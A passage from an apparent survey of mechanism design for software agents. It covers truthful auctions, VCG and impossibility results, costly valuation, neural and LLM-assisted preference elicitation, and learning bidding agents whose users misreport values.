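The first term is what the agent would pay on average if it paid its full bid whenever it won. The integral is a discount, which is an honest agent's average gain. The discount has to grow with the bid because an agent that values the item at one dollar more than another agent does could copy that agent's lower bid and gain one dollar more than that agent each time it won.

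For the hockey ticket, $x$ is 0 for bids below 900 and 1 for bids above it, so the agent that bids 1,000 gets a discount of 100 and pays 900. The formula also fits the random-price procedure. With prices spread evenly between 0 and 150 dollars, $x(b) = b/150$, and a buyer who states 100 pays $66.67 - 33.33 = 33.33$ on average. This is the same as a two-in-three chance of buying, at an average price of 50 when she does.

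The condition also restores truthful bidding in auctions that run over several days. Parkes and colleagues suppose that one ticket is sold on Monday and another on Tuesday. Two agents, which value a ticket at $900 and $1,000, will take one on either day, and a third, which values it at $400, arrives on Tuesday. If each ticket is sold in a separate second-price auction and every agent bids honestly, the $1,000 agent pays $900 on Monday and the $900 agent pays $400 on Tuesday. Each auction is strategyproof on its own, but the $1,000 agent would do better to wait if it expects the second sale. Charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won a ticket on any day it was present removes this incentive, and both winners then pay $400.

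Roger Myerson used the same analysis in 1981 to find the auction of a single item that earns the most on average. The seller replaces each valuation by

$$\psi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F$ is the distribution of valuations and $f$ its density, and sells to the agent with the highest $\psi$ if that is positive. This works directly when $\psi$ rises with $v$. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 100, $\psi(v) = 2v - 100$, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50. With two bidders, the minimum raises average revenue from 33.3 to 41.7. The seller sometimes keeps an item that a bidder values at 40, so the extra revenue comes at the expense of efficiency.

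### What no mechanism can achieve

All of these rules use money. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about decisions made without it. If there are at least three outcomes, people may rank them in any order, and every outcome wins under some set of reports, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite. The meeting scheduler that Alice manipulated had three days to choose from and no dictator, so there had to be some case in which a person could gain by lying.

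One solution is to limit the preferences people are assumed to have. Parkes and colleagues imagine a university deciding where along a mall to display a whale skeleton. Each student has a favourite spot and likes other spots less the farther they are from it. If three students prefer the spots at 100, 200 and 400 metres, the university can choose the median, 200. The student who prefers 100 can change the median only by reporting a spot beyond 200, which would move the skeleton even farther from 100. Choosing the average, 233 metres, would not work, because the student who prefers 200 could get exactly that by reporting 100.

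VCG allows any preferences over the outcomes but drops the assumption that there is no money. When everyone reports honestly to the scheduler, Alice's presence moves the meeting from Monday to Tuesday. If the scheduler's figures are in dollars, this change costs Bob and Cory a total of $3, so Alice pays $3 and keeps a gain of $5. If she lies to get Wednesday, she pays $8 for a day worth $10 to her, which leaves her $3 worse off than if she had been honest. Sandholm points out in *Automated Mechanism Design* that such payment rules assume that an agent's value for an outcome does not depend on how much money it has, that it doesn't care what others pay, and that it is risk-neutral.

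Bob pays 1 dollar and Cory nothing, so the group has 4 dollars to dispose of. In an auction the seller would take the money, but here there is no seller. If the three split it equally, Cory can gain by claiming that Monday is worth 15 to him instead of 11. The meeting stays on Tuesday, Alice's payment rises from 3 to 7, and Cory's share of the money doubles. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if agents may have any valuations, no mechanism can always choose the efficient outcome, make honesty a dominant strategy and have payments that add up to zero.

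A group can give up the balanced budget by burning the 4 dollars or sending them to an outsider. It can instead give up efficiency by picking one person at random, ignoring that person's preferences and giving that person whatever the other two pay under VCG. If it picks Cory, the meeting stays on Tuesday and he receives 2 dollars. If it picks Bob, the meeting moves to Wednesday and the total value falls from 19 to 16.

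The third possibility is to give up dominant strategies. In the expected-externality mechanism, each agent pays the average loss it causes others, given the likely distribution of their types. These payments can balance, but honesty is then only an equilibrium, and agents need correct beliefs about one another. Some agents may also prefer not to participate, and this problem is especially serious when a buyer and a seller both have private valuations.

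### Bidding when the valuation is uncertain

A bidder's attitude to risk makes no difference in a second-price auction if it knows its valuation, because honesty gives the best result against every possible rival bid. It does matter if the bidder is unsure what the item is worth. Eső and White (2001), in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions*, prove that such a bidder should bid the price at which winning and losing are equally good. If $w$ is her wealth and $V$ the item's uncertain value, that price $b$ satisfies

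$$\mathbb{E}[u(w + V - b)] = u(w).$$

Suppose a buyer has 100 dollars, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and a bicycle is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 dollars to her. She should bid 96. Winning at that price leaves her with the equivalent of 64 or 144 dollars, which gives a utility of 8 or 12. The average is 10, the same utility she gets from keeping her 100 dollars. She would rather win at any lower price and lose at any higher one, so the earlier proof applies with 96 in place of $v$. Her agent would be wrong to report the bicycle's average value of 100, so it has to know her attitude to risk even under a strategyproof rule.

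Eső and White conclude from this that bidders whose aversion to risk declines with wealth are better off when the items are risky. The buyer takes 4 dollars off her bid because of the risk. But if she wins and pays 60, she is richer than if she paid 96, and the same risk costs her only about 2.90. If her rivals also bid 4 dollars less, the price falls by more than the risk costs her. The seller is worse off, which Eső and White think may explain why some auctions let the winner change their mind.

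When the probabilities are unknown, whether a bidder has a single best bid depends on the decision rule she follows. Suppose a buyer whose utility is linear in money can say only that the chance of the higher value is between 40% and 60%. Under the maxmin rule, she uses the lower figure and bids 92. Under Bewley's rule, she cannot rank winning against losing at any price between 92 and 108, so no single bid is best.

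Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, studied bidders of this second sort in auctions of several identical items. They proved that Vickrey's mechanism no longer has dominant strategies and that every mechanism with dominant strategies performs badly. But if bidders avoid bids that are clearly worse than another bid, the total value under Vickrey's mechanism is close to the best possible even in the worst case. The single-item auction shows why the loss is limited. If each bidder's range is 16 dollars wide and everyone bids within their range, the winner's true value is at most 32 dollars below anyone else's.

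### When finding out the value costs something

A bidder can often reduce its uncertainty, but at a cost, like the buyer who could take a test ride before stating her price. In an auction, whether this is worthwhile depends on the highest rival bid. Suppose a risk-neutral buyer can pay 10 dollars for an inspection that tells her whether the bicycle is worth 60 or 140, and otherwise bids 100:

| Highest rival bid | Average gain without inspection | Average gain with inspection, after its cost |
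|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 0 | −10 |

The inspection is worthwhile only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 120. Whether she should inspect therefore depends on the other bids, although her best bid after that decision does not. Her strategy includes both choices, so she has no dominant strategy. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists this among several limitations of the Vickrey auction for software agents.

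The inspection may itself be a computation. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* describes trucking companies that bid for an extra delivery. To find out what the delivery would cost, a company has to plan its routes both with and without it, and both are hard optimisation problems. The company may save computation by starting with a competitor's problem. Suppose the bicycle buyer knows that her only rival will bid either 100 or 150, which are equally likely, and can find out which for 2 dollars. If she inspects the bicycle regardless, her average gain after the cost is zero. If she investigates the rival first and inspects only when the rival will bid 100, she gains 3 dollars on average.

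Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, they prove that it can occur in equilibrium in second-price and ascending auctions, where bidders who know their valuations have no reason to study one another. The result depends on computing having a cost. If computing time is free but limited by a deadline, a bidder in a single-item auction of either type uses all of it on its own valuation.

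Larson and Sandholm then ask whether a better mechanism could prevent the waste. It would have to leave the agents' valuations for them to work out, give no agent a reason to work on a rival's valuation, give no agent a reason to send a misleading report, and still let reports affect the outcome. No mechanism that collects only reports about valuations can meet all four conditions in every case. The operator could avoid the problem by collecting each agent's data, algorithms and computing costs and calculating the valuations itself, but Larson and Sandholm consider this impractical. It is easier with software than with people, since a program can be copied to the operator, but the operator would need every bidder's trust and enough computing power to do every agent's calculations.

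Larson and Sandholm cite a result by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki that VCG gives agents the right incentive to learn about their own private valuations. An agent's gain under VCG changes by the same amount as the total value, so research that leaves the agent better off also leaves the group better off. But Larson and Sandholm show that when agents can also study one another's valuations, selfish choices about what to compute can make an auction's outcome arbitrarily worse.

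### Ascending auctions and obvious dominance

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival left. If every bidder stays in until the price reaches their valuation, the winner and the price are the same as in a sealed second-price auction. Shengwu Li explained in 2017 why the ascending version is still easier to play well. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

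A bidder values an item at 100, and the price has reached 60. Leaving now gives her zero, while staying with a plan to leave at 100 might give her a gain and cannot give her a loss. Once the price reaches 100, staying can no longer give her a gain. She does not have to think about what the other bidders will do.

In the sealed auction, the worst result of bidding 100 is also zero, because she may lose. But the best result of bidding 110 is a gain of 100, if nobody else bids. To see that bidding 110 is still a mistake, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. Li found in laboratory experiments that people played their dominant strategy more often when it was obvious.

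Obvious strategyproofness also reduces the need to trust the auctioneer. An auctioneer who has seen a sealed bid can invent a rival bid just below it, which gives a wary bidder a reason to bid less. In the ascending auction, the winner never reveals the most she would have paid, and leaving at her valuation remains her best plan even if some other bidders are fake. But she still needs to know her valuation, so the ascending format does not solve the problem of costly inspection. Relatively few rules also meet Li's standard.

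### Mechanisms designed by computer

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed letting a computer search for the best mechanism for one specific situation. The designer lists the possible outcomes, the possible types and their probabilities. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each combination of reports. Nobody should gain by lying, and everyone should be willing to take part. Both requirements are linear inequalities in the unknowns, so a linear program finds the best mechanism quickly when the number of agents is small and fixed. If the designer rules out random draws, the problem generally becomes NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

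Sandholm's example is a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each is strongly attached to it with probability 0.2 and otherwise cares little. Having it is worth 100 to an attached spouse and 2 to the other type, and joint ownership gives each of them half as much. Both would lose 10 if the arbitrator burned it. No money changes hands. The program found these mechanisms, and the last row gives the average total utility each one produces:

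| Who reports being attached | Honesty dominant | Honesty an equilibrium | Equilibrium with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Husband gets it | Joint ownership | Husband 57%, wife 43% |
| Husband only | Husband gets it | Husband gets it | Husband gets it |
| Wife only | Husband gets it | Wife gets it | Wife gets it |
| Both | Husband gets it | Burn it | Burn it 45%, husband 55% |
| Average total utility | 21.6 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

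The threat of burning the painting deters lies, as payments do in an auction. In the second mechanism, a husband who cares little gets an average payoff of 0.8 by saying so. If he claims to be attached, he gets the painting 80% of the time, but the arbitrator burns it the other 20%, and his average payoff falls to −0.4. The threat works only if the arbitrator would really burn a painting that both spouses love.

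Tailoring a mechanism to one situation can also avoid an impossibility theorem, because the theorems concern rules that must work for every possible preference. Sandholm's program designed a mechanism for deciding whether to build a bridge. The mechanism never discarded money, and honest reporting was an equilibrium in which the bridge was built exactly when it was worth building. However, the design depends on the listed types and probabilities, and if they are wrong, honest reporting may no longer be the best strategy.

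Listing every type is impractical for an auction of ten items, so researchers now train neural networks. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one network to decide who gets what and another to set payments. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, the most that an honest bidder could have gained by lying, given the other bids. Regret becomes small but not zero, and measuring it requires a search for the best lie. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that this search can understate regret but not overstate it.

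You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, checked how large the understatement is. The usual search starts from random bids and improves them step by step. They first found the best lie about each item separately and started from those. These are their results for three bidders and ten items, where a bidder values an item at 0.5 on average:

| Network | Revenue if bidders are honest | Regret under the original search settings | Regret found by You and colleagues |
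|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

Bidders do gain very little by lying under RegretNet. Under RegretFormer, they can gain nearly the value of an average item, about 70 times more than the original search found. RegretFormer's higher revenue therefore means little, because bidders with that much to gain would not bid honestly.

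Some designs make honesty exactly optimal, but they are less flexible. According to *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), two early networks achieved this only for a single bidder or a single item. *MenuNet* (2026) learns menus of the kind Novikov describes, but for matching markets rather than auctions. When each agent submits one number, the designer can instead use the payment formula above, and only has to ensure that an agent's chance of winning never falls as its number rises. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) includes a step that repairs violations of this condition and verifies the networks with an exact solver. Verification took between 21 and 100 minutes on ten auctions.

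For auctions with several bidders and items, *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) keeps the VCG structure and learns adjustments to it. The auctioneer gives each bidder a weight and adds a fixed bonus to some outcomes, then chooses the outcome with the highest total. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the bonus is 5 for each unsold item. B and C still win, but each now pays 5, so revenue rises from 7 to 10, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. If C had offered only 4, the second item would have stayed unsold.

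The regret figures measure how much a bidder could gain by lying if it already knew every other bid. A bidder that had to choose its lie before knowing them would gain less on average, and RegretNet's 0.0016 would hardly be worth the effort. With RegretFormer, a software bidder that had a copy of the network and a fair idea of its rivals' valuations could, before bidding, run the same search that You and colleagues ran.

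## Choosing which questions to ask when a full report is too long

A bidder may know what it wants but be unable to report it in full. With 20 items for sale, it could win any of $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ non-empty bundles, and the VCG mechanism requires a value for each. A person who named one value every ten seconds would need about four months without a break. An auctioneer, or an agent that interviews its principal, therefore has to work with only a small part of each valuation.

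### How much communication an efficient allocation needs

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that, in general, no series of questions can find the best allocation while skipping nearly all the bundles. To be certain of finding the most valuable division of $L$ items between two bidders, a procedure must transmit at least as much information as one bidder's full valuation, which is $2^L - 1$ numbers. This holds even if the bidders answer every question honestly.

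The proof gives the first bidder a valuation $v$ and the second its mirror image, $\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$, where $M$ is the set of all items. Every division of the items then has the same total value, $v(M)$. Suppose that two valuations $v$ and $v'$, each paired with its own mirror image, led to the same conversation. A bidder's answers depend only on its own valuation and on what it has heard so far, so the conversation would also be the same if the first bidder had $v$ and the second had the mirror image of $v'$, or the other way round. In both of these mixed cases the procedure gives the first bidder the same bundle $S$. For $S$ to be the best choice in both, every other bundle $T$ must satisfy

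$$v(S) - v'(S) \ge v(T) - v'(T) \quad \text{and} \quad v'(S) - v(S) \ge v'(T) - v(T).$$

The difference between $v$ and $v'$ is therefore the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so $v$ and $v'$ are identical. Different valuations must produce different conversations, which means the conversation reveals the whole valuation.

Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one can still require too much communication. Selling all the items as a single lot to the higher of two bidders always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half takes at least $\binom{L}{L/2}$ bits for $L$ items. At 200 keystrokes a minute, typing that much would take about two hours for 20 items and 164 years for 40.

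These are worst cases over all possible valuations, but some restrictions on what bidders may want make the problem much easier. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, a close approximation takes very little communication. If the only restriction is that each extra item adds less value than the last, finding the exact optimum still takes exponentially many numbers, but selling the items one at a time to whoever gains most from each guarantees at least half the best total. Each bidder then has to state only 20 numbers for 20 items.

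Asking in rounds also helps, because early answers can show that some bundles cannot matter. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) proved that, in two kinds of auction, procedures in which everyone reports once, at the same time, need exponentially more communication than procedures with even a modest amount of back-and-forth.

### Minimax regret

An agent with a single principal can stop asking as soon as it knows enough to choose for her, which may be long before it knows her utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use regret to decide both what to recommend and what to ask. Let $U$ be the set of utility functions that fit her answers so far. The worst-case regret of option $x$ is

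$$MR(x) = \max_{u \in U} \max_{x'} \bigl[u(x') - u(x)\bigr],$$

and the agent recommends the option for which this is smallest.

Suppose a buyer is choosing among three bicycles, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) for speed and comfort. Her utility is $w$ times the speed score plus $1 - w$ times the comfort score, and her agent knows only that $w$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Bicycle | Utility if $w$ = 0.3 | Utility if $w$ = 0.8 | Worst-case regret |
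|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 0) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Comfortable (0, 10) | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| All-round (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The agent would recommend the all-round bicycle, which can be at most 2 points worse than the best choice. If that regret is too large, the agent can find out whether $w$ is above 0.6 by asking whether she prefers the fast bicycle to the all-round one, which she can answer without knowing $w$. If she does, the fast bicycle is certainly best and the regret falls to 0. If she doesn't, the all-round bicycle can be at most 1 point worse than the comfortable one. Asking which of those two she prefers then identifies the best bicycle, although the agent still knows $w$ only to within a range.

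Braziunas and Boutilier choose questions in much the same way. Their program finds the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most, here the all-round bicycle and the fast one, and asks about whichever unknown number could shrink the gap between them the most. They tested it on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61 billion possible configurations. To make this manageable, they assumed that utility is a sum of 13 terms that each depend on at most five attributes, which left 378 unknown numbers. Most of their strategies cut the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. They used simulated respondents with 20 randomly drawn utility functions, so the test shows how fast the method works when every answer is correct. A single wrong answer would exclude the true utility function from $U$, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

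A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible utility function, and picks the question with the highest expected benefit. If every $w$ between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally likely, asking about 0.6 raises the buyer's expected utility by 0.4 points and asking about 0.4 raises it by only 0.1, so both methods begin with the same question. Now suppose the shop's records show that hardly any customer has a $w$ above 0.6. The Bayesian agent then asks about 0.4, while the minimax agent still asks about 0.6 because it ignores how rare such customers are. The Bayesian agent will usually need fewer questions. But if this buyer's $w$ is 0.8, the Bayesian agent will recommend the all-round bicycle after her answer, leaving her 2 points worse off.

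The Bayesian approach also requires deciding what counts as a benefit. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, used it to choose which person to ask next for a ranking, given attributes such as age. In tests on artificial data, the standard aim of learning as much as possible about the whole model was a doubtful guide to the group's ranking. They proposed a criterion that focuses on the pair of options whose order is least certain. Like regret, it measures an answer by its effect on the result.

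### Value queries and demand queries

Auctioneers who sell bundles of items mainly use value queries and demand queries. In a value query, the auctioneer asks what a particular bundle is worth to the bidder. In a demand query, the auctioneer states prices and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at 100 dollars, a child trailer at 30, and the two together at 150. At prices of 90 and 40, she would gain 10 from the bicycle alone, lose 10 on the trailer alone, and gain 20 from both, so she asks for both. Her answer doesn't reveal her exact values, but it shows that no bundle would gain her more than the pair at these prices.

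The combinatorial clock auction relies on demand queries. The auctioneer announces a price for each item, bidders name the bundles they want, and prices rise for items that too many bidders want. In a final round, bidders can bid on further bundles, typically up to 500. Ten countries sold radio spectrum this way between 2012 and 2014, for about 20 billion dollars in total.

The weakness of a demand query is that an exact answer requires the bidder to compare every bundle. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, cite laboratory experiments in which bidders looked only at a few bundles they had picked in advance, and the resulting allocations lost between 4% and 11% of the achievable value. They propose an auction that uses value queries instead and lets machine learning choose them:

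1. Ask each bidder for the values of a few random bundles.
2. Train a separate model on each bidder's answers to predict its value for every other bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest predicted total, and ask each bidder about the bundle it would receive there. If it has already valued that bundle, ask about the next best one.
4. Add the answers to the data and repeat until the questions run out.
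5. Choose the final allocation and the payments from the reported values alone.

If a bidder values one item at 1 and a pair at 10, the simplest model would predict a value of 9 for the other item. This prediction may be badly wrong if the items are worth more together, but it affects only which questions come next. Brero and colleagues also prove that the loss from prediction errors depends only on the errors in two allocations, the one the model predicts to be best and the one that is actually best.

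In simulations with 10 bidders, 98 items and 500 questions per bidder, the model-based auction achieved 96.4% of the best possible value and the clock auction achieved 94.2%. In a smaller setting, the clock auction did slightly better because the bidders' valuations were too complicated for the model to represent.

The simulated bidders could state any value without effort, which favours value queries. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* argues that in most real auctions these queries demand too much of bidders, so auctioneers avoid them. One response is to let bidders give a range instead of an exact value, as *iMLCA* (2020) does. Brero and colleagues report that this version reaches similar efficiency. *Prices, Bids, Values* instead learns from both value and demand queries.

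### A language model that interviews the bidder

People often find it easier to describe what they want than to price bundles. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) gives each bidder a language-model proxy that questions the bidder and deals with the auctioneer. The proxy keeps a list of bundles with values, and it values any unlisted bundle the same as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. The auctioneer computes an allocation and prices from these lists, and each proxy finds out whether its bidder is satisfied. If not, the proxy revises its list, and the auction repeats until every bidder is satisfied.

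The baseline was a classical proxy without a language model. It asks a demand query, and if the bidder would prefer another bundle, it asks what that bundle is worth. It then removes the items one at a time, asking whether the value falls, until only the items that matter remain. The method eventually learns the exact valuation, but with six items it can need six value queries for every bundle on the list.

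Huang and colleagues added the language model in stages and counted how many interactions between bidder and proxy it took to reach 75% of the best possible total value:

| Proxy | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model also estimates the values it has not asked about | 4 |
| The same, with one open question at the start | 2 |

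The reported saving is fivefold, from ten interactions to two. It came from the model's guesses about what bundles are worth to a bidder. Letting the model choose the questions made almost no difference by itself. For example, a model told that someone wants tablets for drawing can infer that a stylus is worth more to them alongside a tablet. The proxy reduces each guess by a quarter, because an overestimate could make its bidder pay more than a bundle is worth.

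A language model also played the bidders. For each of three sales (electronics, jams and chutneys, and scooters and bicycles), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini described nine imaginary people, including their tastes and some dollar values, and then answered the proxies' questions on their behalf. The same model ran the proxies, so both sides probably shared assumptions about which items go together, which would make the proxies' guesses look better than they would with real people. Huang and colleagues found that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions, which shows that the descriptions were clear. Real bidders may describe their wishes less clearly, and Huang and colleagues leave experiments with them to future work. The count of interactions also treats them all alike, although an open question takes longer to answer than a question about one price.

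A hybrid proxy that switched to the classical method after ten rounds got close to the bidder's valuation sooner than the classical proxy, but needed about ten more interactions to learn it exactly. The proxy also scales poorly, because it asks the language model for a value for every bundle not yet on its list. This is easy with the 63 bundles in these sales, but with 20 items it would take about a million calls for each bidder.

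### A language model that answers for the student

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having the language model answer a few hundred questions and training a smaller model to fill in the rest. They study course assignment, where a university divides limited places among students without using money. Some business schools, including Wharton, use a system called Course Match, in which students score each course and can add bonuses or penalties for pairs of courses. In earlier laboratory studies, students made little use of these adjustments and made mistakes in their scores. A later version therefore also asks students which of two schedules they prefer.

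In the new scheme, a student fills in the usual form and also describes what she wants in her own words, such as classes close together or labs in the morning. A language model reads the description and answers about 300 of these comparisons for her. In simulations, her final schedule was worth 19.3% more to her on average than the one based on the form alone. Having students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised the value by 14.2%.

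The language model agreed with the student's true preference in only 72% of comparisons. Many unreliable answers can still be better than a few good ones, because random errors partly cancel out. To see how much accuracy the scheme needs, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at random at a fixed rate:

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
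|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

They also prove that when more than half the answers are correct, the student's true valuation is the one that best fits the training data. The last row shows that this helps little when the number of answers is limited. Real errors may also cancel out less well than random ones, because a language model that misreads a student's remark about mornings will repeat the mistake in every comparison that involves mornings.

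The choice of questions still mattered, even though they took no effort from the student. The best selection rule, which favours comparisons between schedules that might be her favourite, gave the 19.3% gain, while random comparisons gave 9.9%. The gain also depended on the language model working through each schedule's good and bad points before answering. When it answered directly, its accuracy fell to 60% and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

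Here too, the students were simulated. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote each description from a table of the student's true values, so the text left out little that mattered. Because Soumalias and colleagues gave every course unlimited places, the experiment measured how well the system learned what students wanted, not how well it divided scarce places. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on the form, the gain fell to 3.9% and was not statistically significant.

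### When an answer affects the next question

In a sealed auction, a bidder's report can change only the outcome and the payments. When the auctioneer asks questions in rounds, an answer also changes later questions, so a bidder may lie to influence them.

VCG payments remove a bidder's incentive to mislead the procedure, provided the procedure always finds the best allocation when bidders answer honestly. Nisan and Segal explain that each bidder's gain then rises and falls with the total value, as in a sealed auction. Computing the payments means solving the problem again without each bidder in turn, which multiplies the communication by at most the number of bidders plus one. Honesty is then a best reply to honest rivals, whatever their valuations, but it is not a dominant strategy, because a rival who answers inconsistently could lead the procedure to a poor allocation in which an honest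 bidder loses out. Nisan and Segal add that banning answers that no valuation could produce would make honesty dominant. Their argument assumes that each rival sticks to one valuation, true or false, rather than choosing which one to imitate as the auction develops.

An auction that stops after a few hundred questions may miss the best allocation, and a bidder can then gain by lying. Brero and colleagues give an example with two items, A and B, and two questions per bidder; the amounts here are ten times theirs. Ann values A at 20 dollars, B at 11 and both at 20. Her rival values each item at 10 and both at 20. The auction happens to ask Ann about B first. If she truthfully says 11, the model, which has no information about A, predicts that A is worth nothing to her and the pair 11. The predicted total value is then 11 if Ann gets the pair, but only 10 if she gets A and her rival gets B,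 so the auction uses its last question to her on the pair. She ends up with B for 10 dollars and gains 1. If she says 9 instead, the predicted total for giving her the pair falls to 9, and the auction asks her about A. She gets A for 10 dollars and gains 10.

Ann's lie also raises the total value from 21 to 30, because it corrects a bad choice of question. Brero and colleagues prove that a lie can benefit Ann only if it raises the total value in this way, provided that the others are honest and her answers cannot affect the total value the others would achieve without her. To make that second condition nearly true, they have the other bidders answer a separate set of questions, chosen as if Ann were absent. They also let Ann volunteer a few values at the start, so she can report that A is worth 20 to her and has no need to lie about B.

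If the auction also finds the best allocation whenever everyone is honest, honesty is an equilibrium. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Brero and colleagues tried various manipulations in simulations and found none that was profitable, but, as with the neural auctions, this does not prove that none exists. They also rely partly on secrecy. The auction starts with random questions and never shows a bidder the others' questions or answers, so Ann could hardly know that saying 9 would help her.

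Huang and colleagues assume that people answer their proxies truthfully. They suggest that free text may discourage manipulation, since people would struggle even to work out which false description would benefit them. But their auction gives people a motive to look for one, because it prices each bundle at the value on the bidder's own list. If a bidder's proxy has learned her valuation perfectly, she pays exactly what the bundle is worth to her and gains nothing.

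## Misreporting to one's own agent

Huang and colleagues assume that people tell their proxies the truth. But a lie can benefit the principal, even though it makes an agent that works only for them pursue the wrong goal. First, rivals react to how the agent bids, so a lie that makes it bid more aggressively may lower the price the principal pays. Second, the agent may turn an honest report into a poor bid, because it follows a crude rule or someone has put a limit on it, and the right lie corrects the bid.

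### Agents that learn to bid

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study two users who each enter a valuation into a software agent once. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. An agent's regret after $T$ auctions is how much more it would have earned with the best single bid, repeated every time:

$$R_i^T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl[u_i(b, b_{-i}^t) - u_i(b_i^t, b_{-i}^t)\bigr].$$

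The agent is regret-minimising if $R_i^T/T$ goes to zero. One such algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts with an equal weight on every possible bid. After each auction it raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, then draws its next bid with probability proportional to its weight. In this model an agent never bids above the value its user reported.

Suppose one user values the item at 40 dollars and the other at 50 (these amounts are 100 times Kolumbus and Nisan's). Under second-price rules, the user with the lower value loses nearly every auction and gains nothing if she is honest with her agent. If she tells her agent that the item is worth 100 dollars, the agent soon wins every auction and pays about 27 dollars on average, so she gains about 13 dollars each time.

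The rival's agent could profitably pay up to 50, but once her agent always bids above 50, it earns zero whether it bids 5 or 50, so its weights stop changing. A few early wins have tilted those weights towards higher bids, but the rival's agent still sometimes bids low, and she then pays a low price because the losing bid sets it. The textbook proof that honesty is dominant takes the rival's bids as given, but here those bids depend on earlier auctions, and therefore on what she told her agent.

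A bigger exaggeration works better. An agent that believes the item is worth 60 starts by spreading its bids evenly between 0 and 60. Five-sixths of them are below 50, so the rival's agent has many early chances to learn that high bids win. If the reported value is 100, only half of the early bids are below 50. As the report rises, the rival's bids stay closer to an even spread between 0 and 50, and the average price approaches 25. Exaggerating is risky, though, because the other user may do it too. If he reports much more than 50, she can end up paying more than 40 for each item. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the users and no natural way to predict which one they will reach.

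In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Suppose a user values the item at $40 but tells her agent it is worth $100. If the rival's agent bids around $27, her agent learns to bid just above that. The rival's agent can then win by bidding a little more, and the two push each other up to about $50, so she loses about $10 per auction. When both users are honest, the one with the higher value wins and pays roughly the lower value, as a second-price auction is supposed to ensure. Neither can gain by lying, except by an amount that vanishes in the long run.

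The first-price proof covers two agents and a single item. It assumes that the agents' bids settle into a stable long-run pattern and that the agents rarely choose bids with a clearly worse record than others. Low regret alone is not enough, because two agents that value an item at 100 could have no regret while always bidding the same amount as each other, choosing 0, 46, 64 and 73 equally often. The average price would then be only 46. Truthful reporting also stops being optimal when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots at once. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan derive from their simulations, one of two equally keen users exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 54% of the true value. The auctioneer's share of the total value falls from 31% to 11%.

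The second-price result depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast it with earlier work in which all agents first bid at random for a long time. An agent with a value of 50 then faces enough low bids to learn that bidding 50 is best, and the textbook result holds. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) instead changes the auction so that an honest bid earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Users of a broad class of learning agents then gain almost nothing by misreporting. An operator could do this by occasionally offering the item to a random bidder at a random price, as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Even an agent that usually loses would then learn from its bids. Sellers have good reason to want such a change, since *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that their revenue may fall to zero if learning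 agents can also pay one another outside a second-price auction.

### A false report as a commitment

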